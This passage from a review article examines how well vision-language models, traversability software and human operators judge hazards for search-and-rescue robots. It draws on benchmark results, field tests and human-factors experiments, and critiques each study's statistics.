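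The study queried GPT-4o in October and November 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. It is still one of the tests closest to the rescue setting, because the robot had to look for hazards in a whole room and the researchers counted both missed hazards and false alarms.

### Warnings about safe scenes

In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested how vision-language models judge safe scenes that resemble emergencies. They generated 100 pairs of images, each pairing an emergency, such as a person who needs CPR, with a similar but safe scene, such as CPR training on a mannequin. Three people checked the images and had them revised until all three agreed. The researchers then asked 17 models whether each scene was dangerous or safe.

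The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but they also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. GPT-4o, which had done so well in the workshop, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 64.5%. With 100 emergencies and 100 safe scenes, this means about 54 false alarms. (The text of the paper gives GPT-4o a false-positive rate of 38%, which is inconsistent with the precision and recall in its own table.)

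The safe scenes were deliberately deceptive, so GPT-4o would probably raise fewer false alarms in an ordinary corridor. Four of the models also over-warned when judging 25 pairs of real photographs, with recall of 88% to 100% and precision of 57% to 68%, so the problem does not seem to be limited to generated images.

The decision threshold explains some of this. When the researchers told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, the models raised fewer false alarms and missed more emergencies. The researchers also tried different thresholds on the probabilities from three models. They conclude that false alarms outnumber misses even at the threshold that best balances precision and recall, but their figures for two of the models suggest the opposite. InternVL3-8B, for example, had a precision of 78% and a recall of 63% at that threshold, or about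 18 false alarms and 37 misses for every 100 emergencies.

Changing the threshold for calling a scene dangerous cannot fix a model that does not separate dangerous scenes from safe ones. Given a random emergency and a random safe scene, InternVL3-8B rated the emergency as more dangerous about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) suspected that models treat anything unusual as dangerous. They labelled 610 generated images separately for hazards and for anomalies, which look out of place but may be harmless, such as a red costume at an emergency scene that might be mistaken for blood. They found that models frequently confuse hazards and anomalies.

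The prompt made a large difference. When six models had to work through the question in steps, they found 96% to 99% of the hazards, but their precision was only 60% to 73%. When the prompt contained four worked examples instead, precision rose to 75% to 82%, but the models found only 79% to 90% of the hazards. Error rates can be calculated because the test used equal numbers of images from each category. For Gemini 3 Flash, the examples reduced false alarms from about 36% of the images without hazards to 19%, and increased misses from 4% of the hazards to 12%.

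A rescue team could reasonably prefer either version, depending on how burdensome a precaution is and how soon people start to ignore the warnings. The real error rates may be higher than these because Indukuri and colleagues left out images the annotators could not agree on.

### Current models

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 300 planned robot arm movements in simulation, of which 100 were hazardous and 200 were safe. For each movement, the models received the current camera views, the arm's position and its commands for roughly the next second. They then estimated the probability that the movement would cause a hazard, such as a collision, a falling object or a knife touching someone's hand.

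The ground truth is better than in most of the other tests because the simulator carries out each movement and records what happens. The researchers counted a probability of at least 0.5 as a warning. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows five of the ten general models and Safe-Guard, a small detector the researchers trained for this task.

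| Model | Hazards detected, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 200 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 71 | 50 | 73.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 73 | 56 | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73 | 66 | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 32 | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 17 | 63.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 94 | 10 | 94.5% |

Models no longer generally over-warn. Claude Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed 65 of the 100 hazards. Kimi K3 missed more than half of the hazards, although it rated a random hazardous movement as riskier than a random safe one about 81% of the time. It would probably do better with a threshold below 0.5.

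The general models were also at a disadvantage because much of the information came as numbers. In one of the two simulators, where the commands were joint positions for two arms, most models detected few of the collisions. Shan and colleagues later gave the three best models predicted images of the outcome, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and three worked examples. GPT-6-Astra then detected 86 hazards, and its balanced accuracy rose to 81%.

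It is hard to say what these results mean for search and rescue. Predicting whether a gripper will hit a mug in the next second is different from judging whether a stairwell is safe, and a model could be good at only one. The results do show that strong general models can still make many errors about physical danger, and that a small detector trained for one task can do that task better than they can.

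### Hazard maps and warnings on moving robots

*Language as Cost* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks hazards on the map a robot uses to plan its route. GPT-4o lists possible hazards in the camera image, including events that have not happened yet, such as someone opening a closed door. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each hazard an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. Other software then outlines the object in the image, uses depth data to place it on a grid and spreads the score over nearby cells.

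If a hazard has score a, a cell at distance r from it receives the cost

(a/3) × exp(−r²/2σ²),

where σ sets how far the hazard's influence extends. With a score of 2 and σ = 1 m, the cost is 0.67 at the hazard, 0.40 at 1 m and 0.09 at 2 m. Where hazards overlap, the cell takes the highest cost, and solid obstacles always cost 1. These costs are not danger levels, since the score grades how serious the hazard seems.

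The researchers tested the map on a simulated four-legged robot in three situations, with ten runs each. A danger sign appeared that was not on the original map, a door opened suddenly, or a seated person stood up and pushed back their chair. With this map, the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 30 runs. With a map that showed only visible obstacles, it avoided the sign every time but failed in all 20 runs with the door or the chair. A third method, which learns from collisions, succeeded in 27 of the 30 runs.

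These runs show that anticipating a hazard can prevent a collision, but they do not test how accurately the robot recognises hazards. A robot that avoided every door and chair would also have succeeded in all 30 runs, but it would make many pointless detours in a real building. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lengthen journeys but do not report by how much. They also made maps from real recordings of a hallway and snowy ground, but did not score them.

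Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, had a real robot patrol corridors and a kitchen. One model captioned the camera image, and GPT-4 rated the risk from 0 to 10 using the caption and a summary of the important parts of the image. The robot then spoke a warning suited to the rating, such as a calm remark about a knife in the kitchen or an urgent alert about one in a corridor.

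The system's detection accuracy was 80% in more than 60 runs, compared with 70% for a version that judged the object alone and treated every knife as high risk. If each figure comes from about 60 runs, the difference is only six runs and could easily be due to chance. Oza and colleagues do not separate misses from false alarms, and each run involved a single indoor hazard.

The warnings were slow, arriving on average about 12 seconds after the camera image, mostly because the robot had to wait for models running in the cloud. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 6 m in that time. The hazard map was faster, at about 4 seconds per round of questions to the models, but it also relied on models from OpenAI, which might be unreachable from inside a collapsed building.

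A warning can also come too early. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 438 simulated or AI-generated videos in which a household robot does something unsafe, and asked models to say when the danger begins. In 38% of the videos, GPT-5.1 warned before there was any visible sign of danger, and in 29% it missed the hazard. In only 14% did it warn after the danger was visible but early enough to stop the robot comfortably. If the models had only had to say whether each video was dangerous, the premature warnings would have counted as correct.

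### What causes the errors

GPT-4o missed only one hazard in the workshop, a gas cylinder that stood behind another object. The cylinder was hard or impossible to see from where the robot took its photo, so a better model would not necessarily have found it, though a second viewpoint might have helped. Software can also miss hazards when it discards old images. Pu and colleagues describe a hazard that their monitoring system missed because the important clues were visible only in earlier frames, which its reasoning model no longer had.

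All five of GPT-4o's errors in the workshop occurred where objects were close together, so clutter may have contributed to them. The researchers suspect that denser scenes will increase the error rate, which would make the model less reliable in collapsed buildings. Five errors in one room are not enough to establish this. Testing it would require adding objects to the same scene step by step and recording when the model starts to fail.

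Two of the workshop's false alarms were invented objects. In a scene with an unsecured gas cylinder and a blocked safety shower, GPT-4o also reported a container of flammable liquid that was not there. A rescuer who sees the photo with the warning may quickly notice the mistake, but one who only hears the warning might waste time looking for the container or change route to avoid it. There is weak evidence that smoke makes the problem worse for some models. Yara used keywords to score answers for invented details and overconfident wording, which gives only a rough measure. The score of an older model, BLIP-2, rose from 0.35 on clear images to 0.49 in smoke, while Gemini's stayed at 0.44.

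The other two false alarms were wrong descriptions of real hazards. For example, GPT-4o described the unsecured gas cylinder as "in a safety zone". Such an error may be more dangerous than an invented object, because it could reassure someone who should be careful. A yes-or-no test can miss these errors. When Choi and colleagues asked models what to do about the emergencies they had recognised, one model responded to a picture of surfers in a thunderstorm by advising that they be warned about a large wave. It had correctly called the scene dangerous, but its advice did not address the lightning.

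In the same study, over-warning usually came from poor judgement about context rather than poor vision. In 88% to 98% of the errors, depending on the model, the model identified what was in the picture but exaggerated the risk, for example by claiming that a child's shirt could cause choking. However, in most of the seven safe images that fooled all 17 models, the models misidentified what they were shown, mistaking ketchup for blood or a flood on a poster for a real flood. More recent models still have trouble with context. In the robot-arm test, eight of the ten models detected every case in which a knife would touch a person's hand, but seven of those eight also raised an alarm in at least 86% of the cases where the hand was out of the way. They apparently reacted to the knife and ignored the position of the hand.

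Unfamiliar scenes can cause both false alarms and missed hazards. A general model that mistakes unusual things for dangerous ones may raise alarms everywhere after an earthquake, when almost nothing is in its usual place. A specialised detector may miss hazards unlike those in its training data. Safe-Guard's average balanced accuracy was 92.1% on new examples of mostly familiar tasks, but 75.9% on four tasks not included in its training. On a sample from those four tasks, its lead over GPT-6-Astra with the extra information shrank to less than three percentage points. Disaster sites differ from one another and from most training data, so a specialised detector would probably do worse there than its score on familiar scenes suggests.

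## Tests of how well robots judge terrain

Researchers can compare robot and human judgments of terrain more closely than judgments of most other hazards, because the robot can test them by driving over the ground. If a person thinks a slope is too steep for a robot and the robot climbs it, the person was wrong, and no expert panel is needed to decide. However, one safe crossing does not prove that ground is safe, and few teams will wreck a robot to confirm that ground is dangerous.

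Traversability is whether, and how safely, a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. It depends on the robot as much as on the ground, since stairs that a four-legged robot climbs easily will stop most wheeled ones. Software usually gives each patch of ground a score, which a route planner treats as a penalty when choosing a path, but the score does not necessarily measure danger.

### Three ways to estimate traversability

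The oldest approach uses geometry. A laser scanner (lidar) or depth camera measures distances, and software builds a grid of heights from them. It then calculates slope, step height and roughness and compares them with the robot's limits. For example, *Traverse the Non-Traversable* (Pan, Datar and colleagues, 2024) estimates how far a robot will tilt from the height of the ground under each wheel. If the left wheels are 0.2 m higher than the right wheels and 0.5 m from them horizontally, the tilt is arctan(0.2/0.5), or about 22°.

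Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely driven robots, note that a robot judging terrain by its shape can mistake bushes for obstacles because they stick up, and can overlook mud because it may barely show in the shape of the ground. Sensors can also miss obstacles. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, simulated a robot whose lidar scanned a single horizontal plane. It reached its goal in only 17 of 50 runs, often failing because rocks and parking blocks lay below the beam.

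Cameras can distinguish mud from gravel, so a second approach is to train software on images that people have labelled. The labellers usually outline each region and name its terrain, and designers then give each name a score for how hard that terrain is to cross. Labelling is slow, and the names may be too general. *STONE Dataset* (2026) points out that two regions with the same label, such as "grass" or "rubble", can differ in traversability because of their slope, height or roughness.

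In *W-RIZZ*, Schreiber, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) simplified labelling by asking people only which of two points was easier to cross, or whether the two were equal. Labelling 16,558 images with 24,837 such comparisons took about three working days.

The third approach generates labels from driving. Software projects the robot's recorded path onto images taken shortly before the robot drove it, and marks the ground the wheels crossed as passable. Some systems also record how much the wheels slipped.

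Nobody has to label these images, but they still reflect human judgement, because a person often chose the route. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on aerial data and 1,130 km of human driving. On seven test routes, operators intervened about 85% less often with this software than when the robot planned only from its immediate surroundings. *TravSUITE* (Triest and Shaban, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the terrain penalties that would explain the routes in the driving data. If drivers always steer around a bog, software of this kind learns the drivers' opinion of the bog rather than what happens to a robot that enters it.

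### Labels from driving against labels from people

Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, compared labels from driving with human labels on a real robot. Their software uses one ordinary camera and runs at about 15 frames per second without a graphics processor. A pre-trained network describes each patch of the image, and a second, small network scores how traversable the patch is. They trained four versions of the small network, which differed in where the labels came from.

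Three versions learned from 104,083 frames recorded by an all-terrain vehicle (ATV):

- **Path only.** The strip that the wheels cover in the next two seconds is passable. The examples of impassable ground come from outside a margin around that strip.
- **Path and segments.** Another model, SAM3, divides the image into regions such as grass, mud or dirt trail. If a region overlaps the path by at least 5%, all of it counts as passable. Most other regions get no label.
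- **Path and clusters.** The software groups patches that look alike and labels each group by its overlap with the path.

In an open field, the first method labels a strip of grass, and the second labels the whole field. The fourth version was trained on 2,952 images in which people had marked the passable ground. These images came from three other datasets, so this version differed from the rest in the number and type of images as well as in who labeled them.

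The researchers first replayed 24 recorded drives by a Clearpath Husky, a small four-wheeled robot. They compared the penalty that each version assigned to the path the robot had actually taken with the penalties for 100 random alternatives. A result of 0 means the actual path had the lowest penalty, and a random path would be expected to get 50. The averages were 18.1 for path and clusters, 23.8 for path only and 26.5 for path and segments. WildOS, a system with a much larger network, averaged 41.0, but it ran without the lidar it normally uses. The comparison did not include the version trained on human labels.

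This measure uses the robot's route instead of human labels. Software scores higher when it ranks the ground that the robot took above the alternatives, but nobody checked whether those alternatives were dangerous.

In the live test, the Husky drove the same route of about 1.1 km with each version, on the same day and with the same route planner. The table also includes a test on RELLIS-3D, a set of off-road images with human labels. The score for that test is how often the software ranked a random passable point above a random impassable one, so guessing would give 50%.

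| Source of labels | Correct rankings, judged by human labels | Autonomous driving in the live test | Interventions | Longest stretch without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path and segments | 95.6% | 99.0% | 3 | 398 m |
| Path and clusters | 94.8% | 97.7% | 3 | 810 m |
| People | 98.5% | 96.3% | 7 | 280 m |
| Path only | 63.9% | 87.5% | 8 | 197 m |

Human labels did best when tested against other human labels, partly because that test treats human labels as correct. On the road, two of the three kinds of driving labels did better than human labels.

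The live result is weak evidence that driving labels are better. If the two versions needed help equally often, ten interventions would still split 3 to 7 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The counts also include every operator takeover, even when the traversability estimate was right but the planner could not handle a sharp turn. The operator decided when to step in, so the counts also depend on human judgement.

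Bonilla and colleagues think a second measure supports their ranking. They calculated the same path-cost percentile for the live runs and got 13.9 for path and segments, 15.0 for human labels, 16.6 for path and clusters and 22.1 for path only. They say the first three are in the same order as on RELLIS-3D, but human labels ranked first on RELLIS-3D, not second. The measure also seems partly circular in a live test, since the planner chose each path because that version's own map gave it a low cost.

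The paper also concludes that driving labels can match or exceed human ones when the robot that uses them also collected them. But the labels came from an ATV and the robot was a Husky, so the test did not cover that case. The result suggests that driving labels can carry over to a different vehicle, at least on a route through forest and gravel, which is in one way more encouraging.

Schreiber and colleagues got the opposite result. They compared software trained on their human labels with WayFAST, which learns from measurements of the robot's traction, and counted how often each disagreed with people about pairs of points. The software trained on human labels disagreed on 12.5% of pairs and WayFAST on 31.1%. WayFAST did only slightly better than software that called every pair equal, which would have disagreed on about 35% because people had labelled about 65% of the test pairs as equal.

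That measure again favours human labels, but a live test gave a similar result. A small wheeled robot tried to drive about 20 m through a grove of trees. With human labels it succeeded in all five attempts, and with WayFAST it hit a tree every time. The robot's camera differed from the one used for the training images, which affected WayFAST much more than the system trained on human labels. After the researchers gave WayFAST a depth camera and new training data, it succeeded in four of five attempts, while plain lidar succeeded in all five.

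The two studies may conflict less than they seem. In both, human labels worked better than labels taken only from the ground under the robot. The driving labels that did better than human ones also covered the rest of the surface the robot had driven on. Bonilla and colleagues credit this wider coverage for the improvement. Another possible reason is that their path-only version used places the ATV had not visited as examples of impassable ground, though many were probably passable. Retraining it without those examples would help separate the two explanations.

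### Asking a person only when needed

People don't have to label thousands of images in advance. In the system that Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell built, the robot starts with no labels and asks for them on the way. It reduces each camera image to a list of numbers and measures how far this is from the nearest image that a person has already labelled. If the distance exceeds

μ + ασ,

the robot stops and asks for help. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between each labelled image and its nearest neighbour, and a smaller α makes the robot ask more often.

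The person then compares two points in the new image, and compares its least familiar point with a familiar point in an earlier image. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds. The software retrains in about a tenth of a second, and the robot continues driving.

The researchers tested this in a detailed simulation with a forest, a warehouse and a parking lot by day and by night. They ran each method ten times on each of five tasks.

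| Method | Human effort | Goals reached, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | None | 17 |
| Learns from its own driving during the run | None | 11 |
| Same, after a driving lesson | 5 minutes of remote driving | 45 |
| Asks often (α = 1) | About 1 minute of labelling | 47 |
| Asks less often (α = 2) | About 25 seconds of labelling | 40 |
| All labels supplied in advance | 4,858 labelled images | 50 |

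A minute of labelling was about as useful as five minutes of driving. The researchers counted labelled images on two tasks. In successful runs, the robot that frequently asked for labels needed a median of 20 images labelled on one task and 26 on the other, while the robot that asked less frequently needed about eight or nine. Runs took about two minutes when the robot asked frequently, compared with 54 to 68 seconds when it had all the labels in advance.

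The main attraction for a rescue team is that nobody has to drive the robot around a dangerous site before it can learn. But someone must be available to answer the robot's questions, and the radio link must work. The robot also asks only when an image looks unfamiliar, so it may not ask about a rotten floor that looks like the sound floor in the last room.

The study did not use the system to drive a real robot. The researchers tested a version trained on simulated images against human labels of real ones. It disagreed with the labels on 15.7% of pairs, compared with 12.6% for a version trained on real images. This suggests the simulated images are realistic enough to be useful, but it doesn't show that a real robot would reach its goal as often.

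### What people know that driving does not reveal

A person can label a cliff edge without driving a robot over it, and can also say which terrain the mission allows a robot to cross. A robot might climb a rubble pile without trouble and without detecting a survivor who may be trapped underneath. A robot carrying the team's only gas sensor should perhaps avoid mud that an expendable scout robot could risk crossing.

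Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, argue that traversability depends on the terrain, the robot and the mission, so no single label can be right for every robot and task. They treat it as a matter of preference, and their software learns a score s for each point in an image from comparisons like those in *W-RIZZ*. If a person says that point B is easier to cross than point A, training pushes s(B) above s(A) by at least a set margin. If the person says the points are equal, training pulls their scores together.

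The software starts from 307 rules written by a language model, each comparing two types of ground. With these rules alone, it disagreed with people on 26.3% of pairs in the same test set that Schreiber and colleagues used. After training on 19,872 human comparisons, it disagreed on 12.3%. With the same training but no rules, it disagreed on 12.8%, so the rules made little difference when there were plenty of human labels. They helped more when labels were scarce, which is more likely at a disaster.

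These results show that the software can learn one set of human preferences quickly, but the researchers never tested whether it could adapt to a new mission with different preferences. Strange errors can also remain after training with the rules and labels. One of the 16 reference patterns that the software uses to recognise ground matched the word "ditch" but still had a high traversability score.

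Comparisons also rank two patches of terrain without showing how much they differ or whether the robot can cross either one. Before a rescuer can decide whether to send the robot at all, someone still has to relate the scores to what happens when it drives.

### Ground that no robot has driven on

A robot's driving record shows where it drove successfully. The areas it didn't cross include walls and holes, but also good ground that the driver had no reason to visit. In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*, Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) describe points outside the driven path as "unobserved rather than verified obstacles". Their scores therefore measure how well the software identifies the driven path, and the researchers don't claim to measure safety.

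de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *I Move Therefore I Learn*, show what happens when software treats unknown ground as impassable. Their robot accepts only ground that resembles places it has already crossed. In a simulated hilly landscape, it had driven along a path and rejected the slopes on either side. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes false claims of safety more than missed routes, while two other methods scored 0.94 and 0.96. After a simulated drive over some of the slopes, its score rose to 0.76.

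The ground truth can also mislabel passable terrain as impassable. In a test on a real campus, the researchers counted grass as impassable until the robot had driven on it. By that standard, their cautious method scored 0.72 and the other two scored 0.37 and 0.20. When the robot later drove onto the grass, it turned out to be passable, so the other two methods had lost points for judging it correctly.

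The opposite mistake, assuming that unknown ground is safe, is more dangerous. *SyNeT* (2026) warns that biased data and rare obstacles can cause errors in software trained without examples of impassable ground. In the images that Schreiber and colleagues examined, WayFAST failed to mark a concrete pillar and a table leg as obstacles. A separate category for unknown ground, such as "inconclusive" in *SAFARI*, avoids both mistakes.

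### Records from a different robot

Terrain labels collected by driving a robot describe what that robot can do. As Bonilla and colleagues explain, a robot that can crush brush will label it as passable, and a smaller robot that learns from those labels may get stuck in it. Even robots from the same manufacturer can differ greatly in weight. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) reports tests on grass and asphalt with two such wheeled robots, one weighing 75 kg and the other 470 kg.

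A light robot's record can make terrain seem safer than it is for heavier robots or people. A damaged floor that holds 75 kg may collapse under 470 kg, or under a firefighter in full equipment. Rescuers should therefore be careful about following a route even if a robot crossed it without trouble.

One remedy is to tell the software which robot it is driving. Capezzuto and colleagues give their software scores for how well each robot copes with each type of ground, which a vision-language model generates from a description of the robot. They tested it on images in which people had drawn suitable paths for wheeled and legged robots. Switching from the wheeled to the legged setting raised the average score of the legged paths from 0.64 to 0.73 and barely changed the score of the wheeled ones.

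That change is in the right direction, but small. The researchers also checked whether the software ranked ground found only on the current robot's path above ground found only on the other's. It did so about 57% of the time with the wheeled setting and 54% with the legged one, when guessing would give 50%. In a live test, a wheeled robot avoided a staircase in seven of ten attempts. The researchers attribute the three failures to the route planner, which cut across an area that the map had correctly marked as hazardous.

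### Labels based on appearance

In *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025) asked seven people to use images to rate 254 puddles and other bodies of water for two robots, from 1 (smooth) to 4 (impassable). The raters had to guess at the depth of the water and the firmness of the bottom, which the images didn't show but which partly determine whether a robot can cross.

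The standard deviation was below 1 for most of the ratings, which Germann and colleagues consider reasonable agreement. On a four-point scale, however, raters can disagree seriously and still have a standard deviation below 1. If two people answer 2, two answer 3 and three answer 4, the standard deviation is only about 0.8, although the group is split over whether the robot can cross at all. Nobody drove a robot through the water, so the study cannot show who was right. The researchers recommend using raters who have worked with the robots in the field.

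People may also underestimate a machine. Pan and colleagues worked with a wheeled robot, a tenth the size of a normal vehicle, that can climb over boulders about as large as itself. Most software would mark these boulders as impassable. The researchers instead used records of earlier drives to learn where the robot's speed differed from the speed it was commanded to drive and where its movements were hard to predict. They combined this with the expected tilt to map the ground, which improved the robot's success rate by up to 50%. A collapsed building may have no flat route, so a rule that forbids all rubble could keep out a capable robot.

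Operators must also judge terrain from a delayed and incomplete video feed. Feng and colleagues say that novices tend to be more cautious than experienced operators and may reject ground that the robot could cross. They propose judging remotely driven systems partly by how closely the operator and the robot agree about traversability. Agreement could reduce conflicts over the controls, but it doesn't show that either judgment is accurate, since both could mistake a flooded pit for a puddle.

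## Experiments on how well people judge hazards

It is easier to judge whether a robot will fit through a gap than how deep a flooded pit is, and researchers can check the answer with a tape measure. The judgement also matters in practice, because a stuck robot stops searching and can destabilise the rubble around it. Keith Jones, who studies robot operators at Texas Tech University, says in *Practice can make search-and-rescue robot operators more accurate* that the robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 performed well overall but often got stuck.

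### Gaps seen through a robot's camera

In experiments published in 2011, Jones, Johnson and Schmidlin asked people to drive a rescue robot through openings in various structures. Untrained operators could accurately judge the robot's size relative to the opening, but they overrated their skill at steering it through. Their judgement of that skill improved with practice.

The difference matters because a robot never drives perfectly straight. Suppose a robot is 50 cm wide and drifts up to 8 cm to either side under a particular operator (invented figures), so it needs a gap of 66 cm. An operator who knows the robot's width but expects a drift of only 3 cm will try a gap of 56 cm.

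Researchers at Clemson University found that people also misjudge whether a robot will fit through a gap. *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation* (Butler, 2008) summarises several of their experiments. In one from 2006, people watched live video as a robot approached a gap, and said whether it could pass without touching the sides. The robot needed 58.0 cm, but on average people accepted gaps down to about 51 cm when the camera was at a medium or high position, and down to 47.8 cm when it was low. Rescue robots commonly carry their cameras at about the low position.

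Another Clemson experiment, using robots of three widths, compared how people judged gaps by video and by direct sight. People who saw the gap directly were slightly too cautious and rejected some gaps the robot could have passed through, while people who saw it by video accepted gaps that were too narrow. A later test with 12 students found the same difference. Those students also overestimated the width of the gaps, which would explain why they accepted ones that were too narrow, but in a similar experiment people estimated the widths accurately and equally well by video and by direct sight. It is therefore unclear how much of the error comes from misjudging the gap and how much from misjudging the robot.

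Butler looked at the gap alone. Thirty-two students each watched 60 short videos of gaps between 15 and 105 cm wide, filmed from 1, 2 or 3 m away, and moved a marker along a track to show how wide each gap was. Half of them could see the front of the robot in the picture and half could not. Their average answers follow two lines:

- Robot in view: estimate = 0.769 × actual width + 8.5 cm
- Robot out of view: estimate = 0.775 × actual width + 13.5 cm

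Butler's robot was 39.5 cm wide. Students who could see the robot judged a gap of that width to be about 39 cm wide, while those who could not see it judged the gap to be about 44 cm. An operator who could not see the robot and relied only on these estimates would drive it into a gap of about 34 cm.

Butler emphasizes the 5 cm difference between the groups, but individual answers varied more than that. The published fit implies that they typically fell about 14 cm from the line, though less for narrow gaps. The average over many students can therefore be nearly right while the one person driving the robot is badly wrong. The laboratory was also clean and well lit, and one wall was made of regular concrete blocks that could serve as a ruler. Operators would probably do worse in rubble, which has no such ruler.

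The Texas Tech and Clemson results conflict on whether people can judge a robot's size against a gap from video. The two groups used different robots and tasks, which may explain the conflict. An operator who overestimates either the size of the gap or their own steering ability will send the robot into places that are too tight.

### Why video misleads people

A single camera gives the operator a flat picture, without the depth information that comes from having two eyes. Gomer (2007), in *Radial Outflow in Teleoperation*, explains that the operator also loses the link between movement and sight. A person walking towards a doorway feels how fast they are moving, which helps them interpret how quickly the doorway appears to grow. An operator at a screen sees the doorway grow without feeling any movement.

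Two cameras can restore some depth perception, but Gomer notes that they need more bandwidth and power, and that long use can cause fatigue and discomfort. Gomer tried a simpler remedy, a single camera that moved back and forth on top of the robot. People positioned the robot at specified distances just as well with a fixed camera, apparently because driving forward already supplied enough motion.

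The evidence on motion is mixed, though. In an earlier Clemson experiment, the researchers covered the screen while the robot moved, and people's estimates of the gap's width were not reliably related to its actual width. Butler's students did equally well whether they saw the robot move or only a still view. But every student saw both kinds of video in mixed order, so they may have used what they learned from the moving ones to interpret the still ones.

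A narrow view also makes sizes ambiguous, because it leaves out familiar objects that could provide a scale. Butler mentions that operators at the World Trade Center had difficulty telling a piece of twisted metal from a firefighter's boot. Having the front of the robot in the picture helped, probably because the operator knows its size.

Camera height causes a subtler error. People judge sizes partly in relation to the height of their own eyes. Butler describes a 1987 experiment in which Mark attached blocks 10 cm thick to people's feet and asked them to judge the highest seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were still their normal height. They could walk around on the blocks between trials, and their answers improved as the trials went on.

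A robot's camera changes the viewer's height by far more than 10 cm. Suppose the camera is 40 cm above the ground and shows a gap 60 cm wide, or 1.5 times the camera's height. A viewer whose eyes are normally 160 cm above the ground, and who judged the gap by that height, would think it was 240 cm wide. Nobody is likely to make an error that large, because the picture contains other clues, but even a slight bias in that direction would make gaps look wider than they are. This fits the Clemson result that the lowest camera produced the worst judgements.

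Fatigue probably adds to all of these errors. Gomer cites the conventional wisdom that rescuers get less than three hours of continuous sleep in the first 48 hours of an incident, whereas the students were presumably better rested. Smoke, dust and poor light also degrade the picture. Five months after the World Trade Center attack, people were still noticing new objects in the robots' video. This confirms that operators overlook things on video, but it does not measure how often.

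### When supervisors step in

Operators of self-driving robots have to judge when the robots are in trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how this judgement varies with experience. Their 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 intermediates who knew some robotics but were new to the simulator and the mission, and five experienced operators.

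Every participant watched the same recordings of a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels, which were based on maps from real deployments. In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into a planned difficulty, such as a narrow passage, a dead end or a steep slope. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

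The researchers defined the right moment to step in as 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who came closer to that moment. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or returning to areas it had already covered. Experienced operators gave the robot time to recover and stepped in when it was exploring inefficiently. One intermediate participant made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes freed itself within that time.

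Experienced operators consistently pointed the robot away from the place where it had failed, while novices and intermediates often pointed it in a less useful direction. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

Jiang and colleagues compared all three groups with a robot that received no help. In three of the four tunnels, human help generally increased the area explored, and experienced operators increased it the most. Averaged over all four tunnels, help from novices made no significant difference. In the remaining tunnel, the robot did better alone. It had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake.

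Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediates 4.2 and experienced operators 6.8.

The study had only five experienced operators, too few to tell us much about experts in general. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 runs as if they came from 108 different people, when each person contributed four. This makes the differences between the groups look more certain than they are. Still, the pattern fits the research on gaps. Novices seem to underrate the robot's ability to recover and overrate their own ability to help it, so they take over too early.

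Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. That would work for a robot that can detect when it is stuck, but it would not have helped in the tunnel where the robot chose the wrong route, because the robot had no indication that anything was wrong.

### How many hazards professionals find

People miss many hazards even when they aren't looking through a robot's camera. In *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards*, Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues (2018) tested 49 people on panoramic photographs of a surface limestone mine. They projected each photograph onto a circular screen, 10 m across, that surrounded the viewer. Participants had up to two minutes per image and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to check which hazard they had been looking at.

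Of the 32 images, 24 contained a total of 101 hazards and eight contained none. The ground truth is good because the researchers put the hazards there. They staged 58 at the mine, such as a blocked fire extinguisher or a misused ladder, and used photo editing to create or enhance the other 43. Former mine inspectors and safety professionals then reviewed the images.

| Group | People | Average years in mining | Hazards found |
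|---|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| Inexperienced miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Students | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

The best individual found 78% of the hazards, short of the 90% that earlier researchers had set as the standard for mastery. The safety professionals had worked in the industry for 20 years on average, but they found only 14 percentage points more of the hazards than the students did. This was the only statistically significant difference between groups. Eiter and colleagues suspect that experience of safety work matters more than general mining experience.

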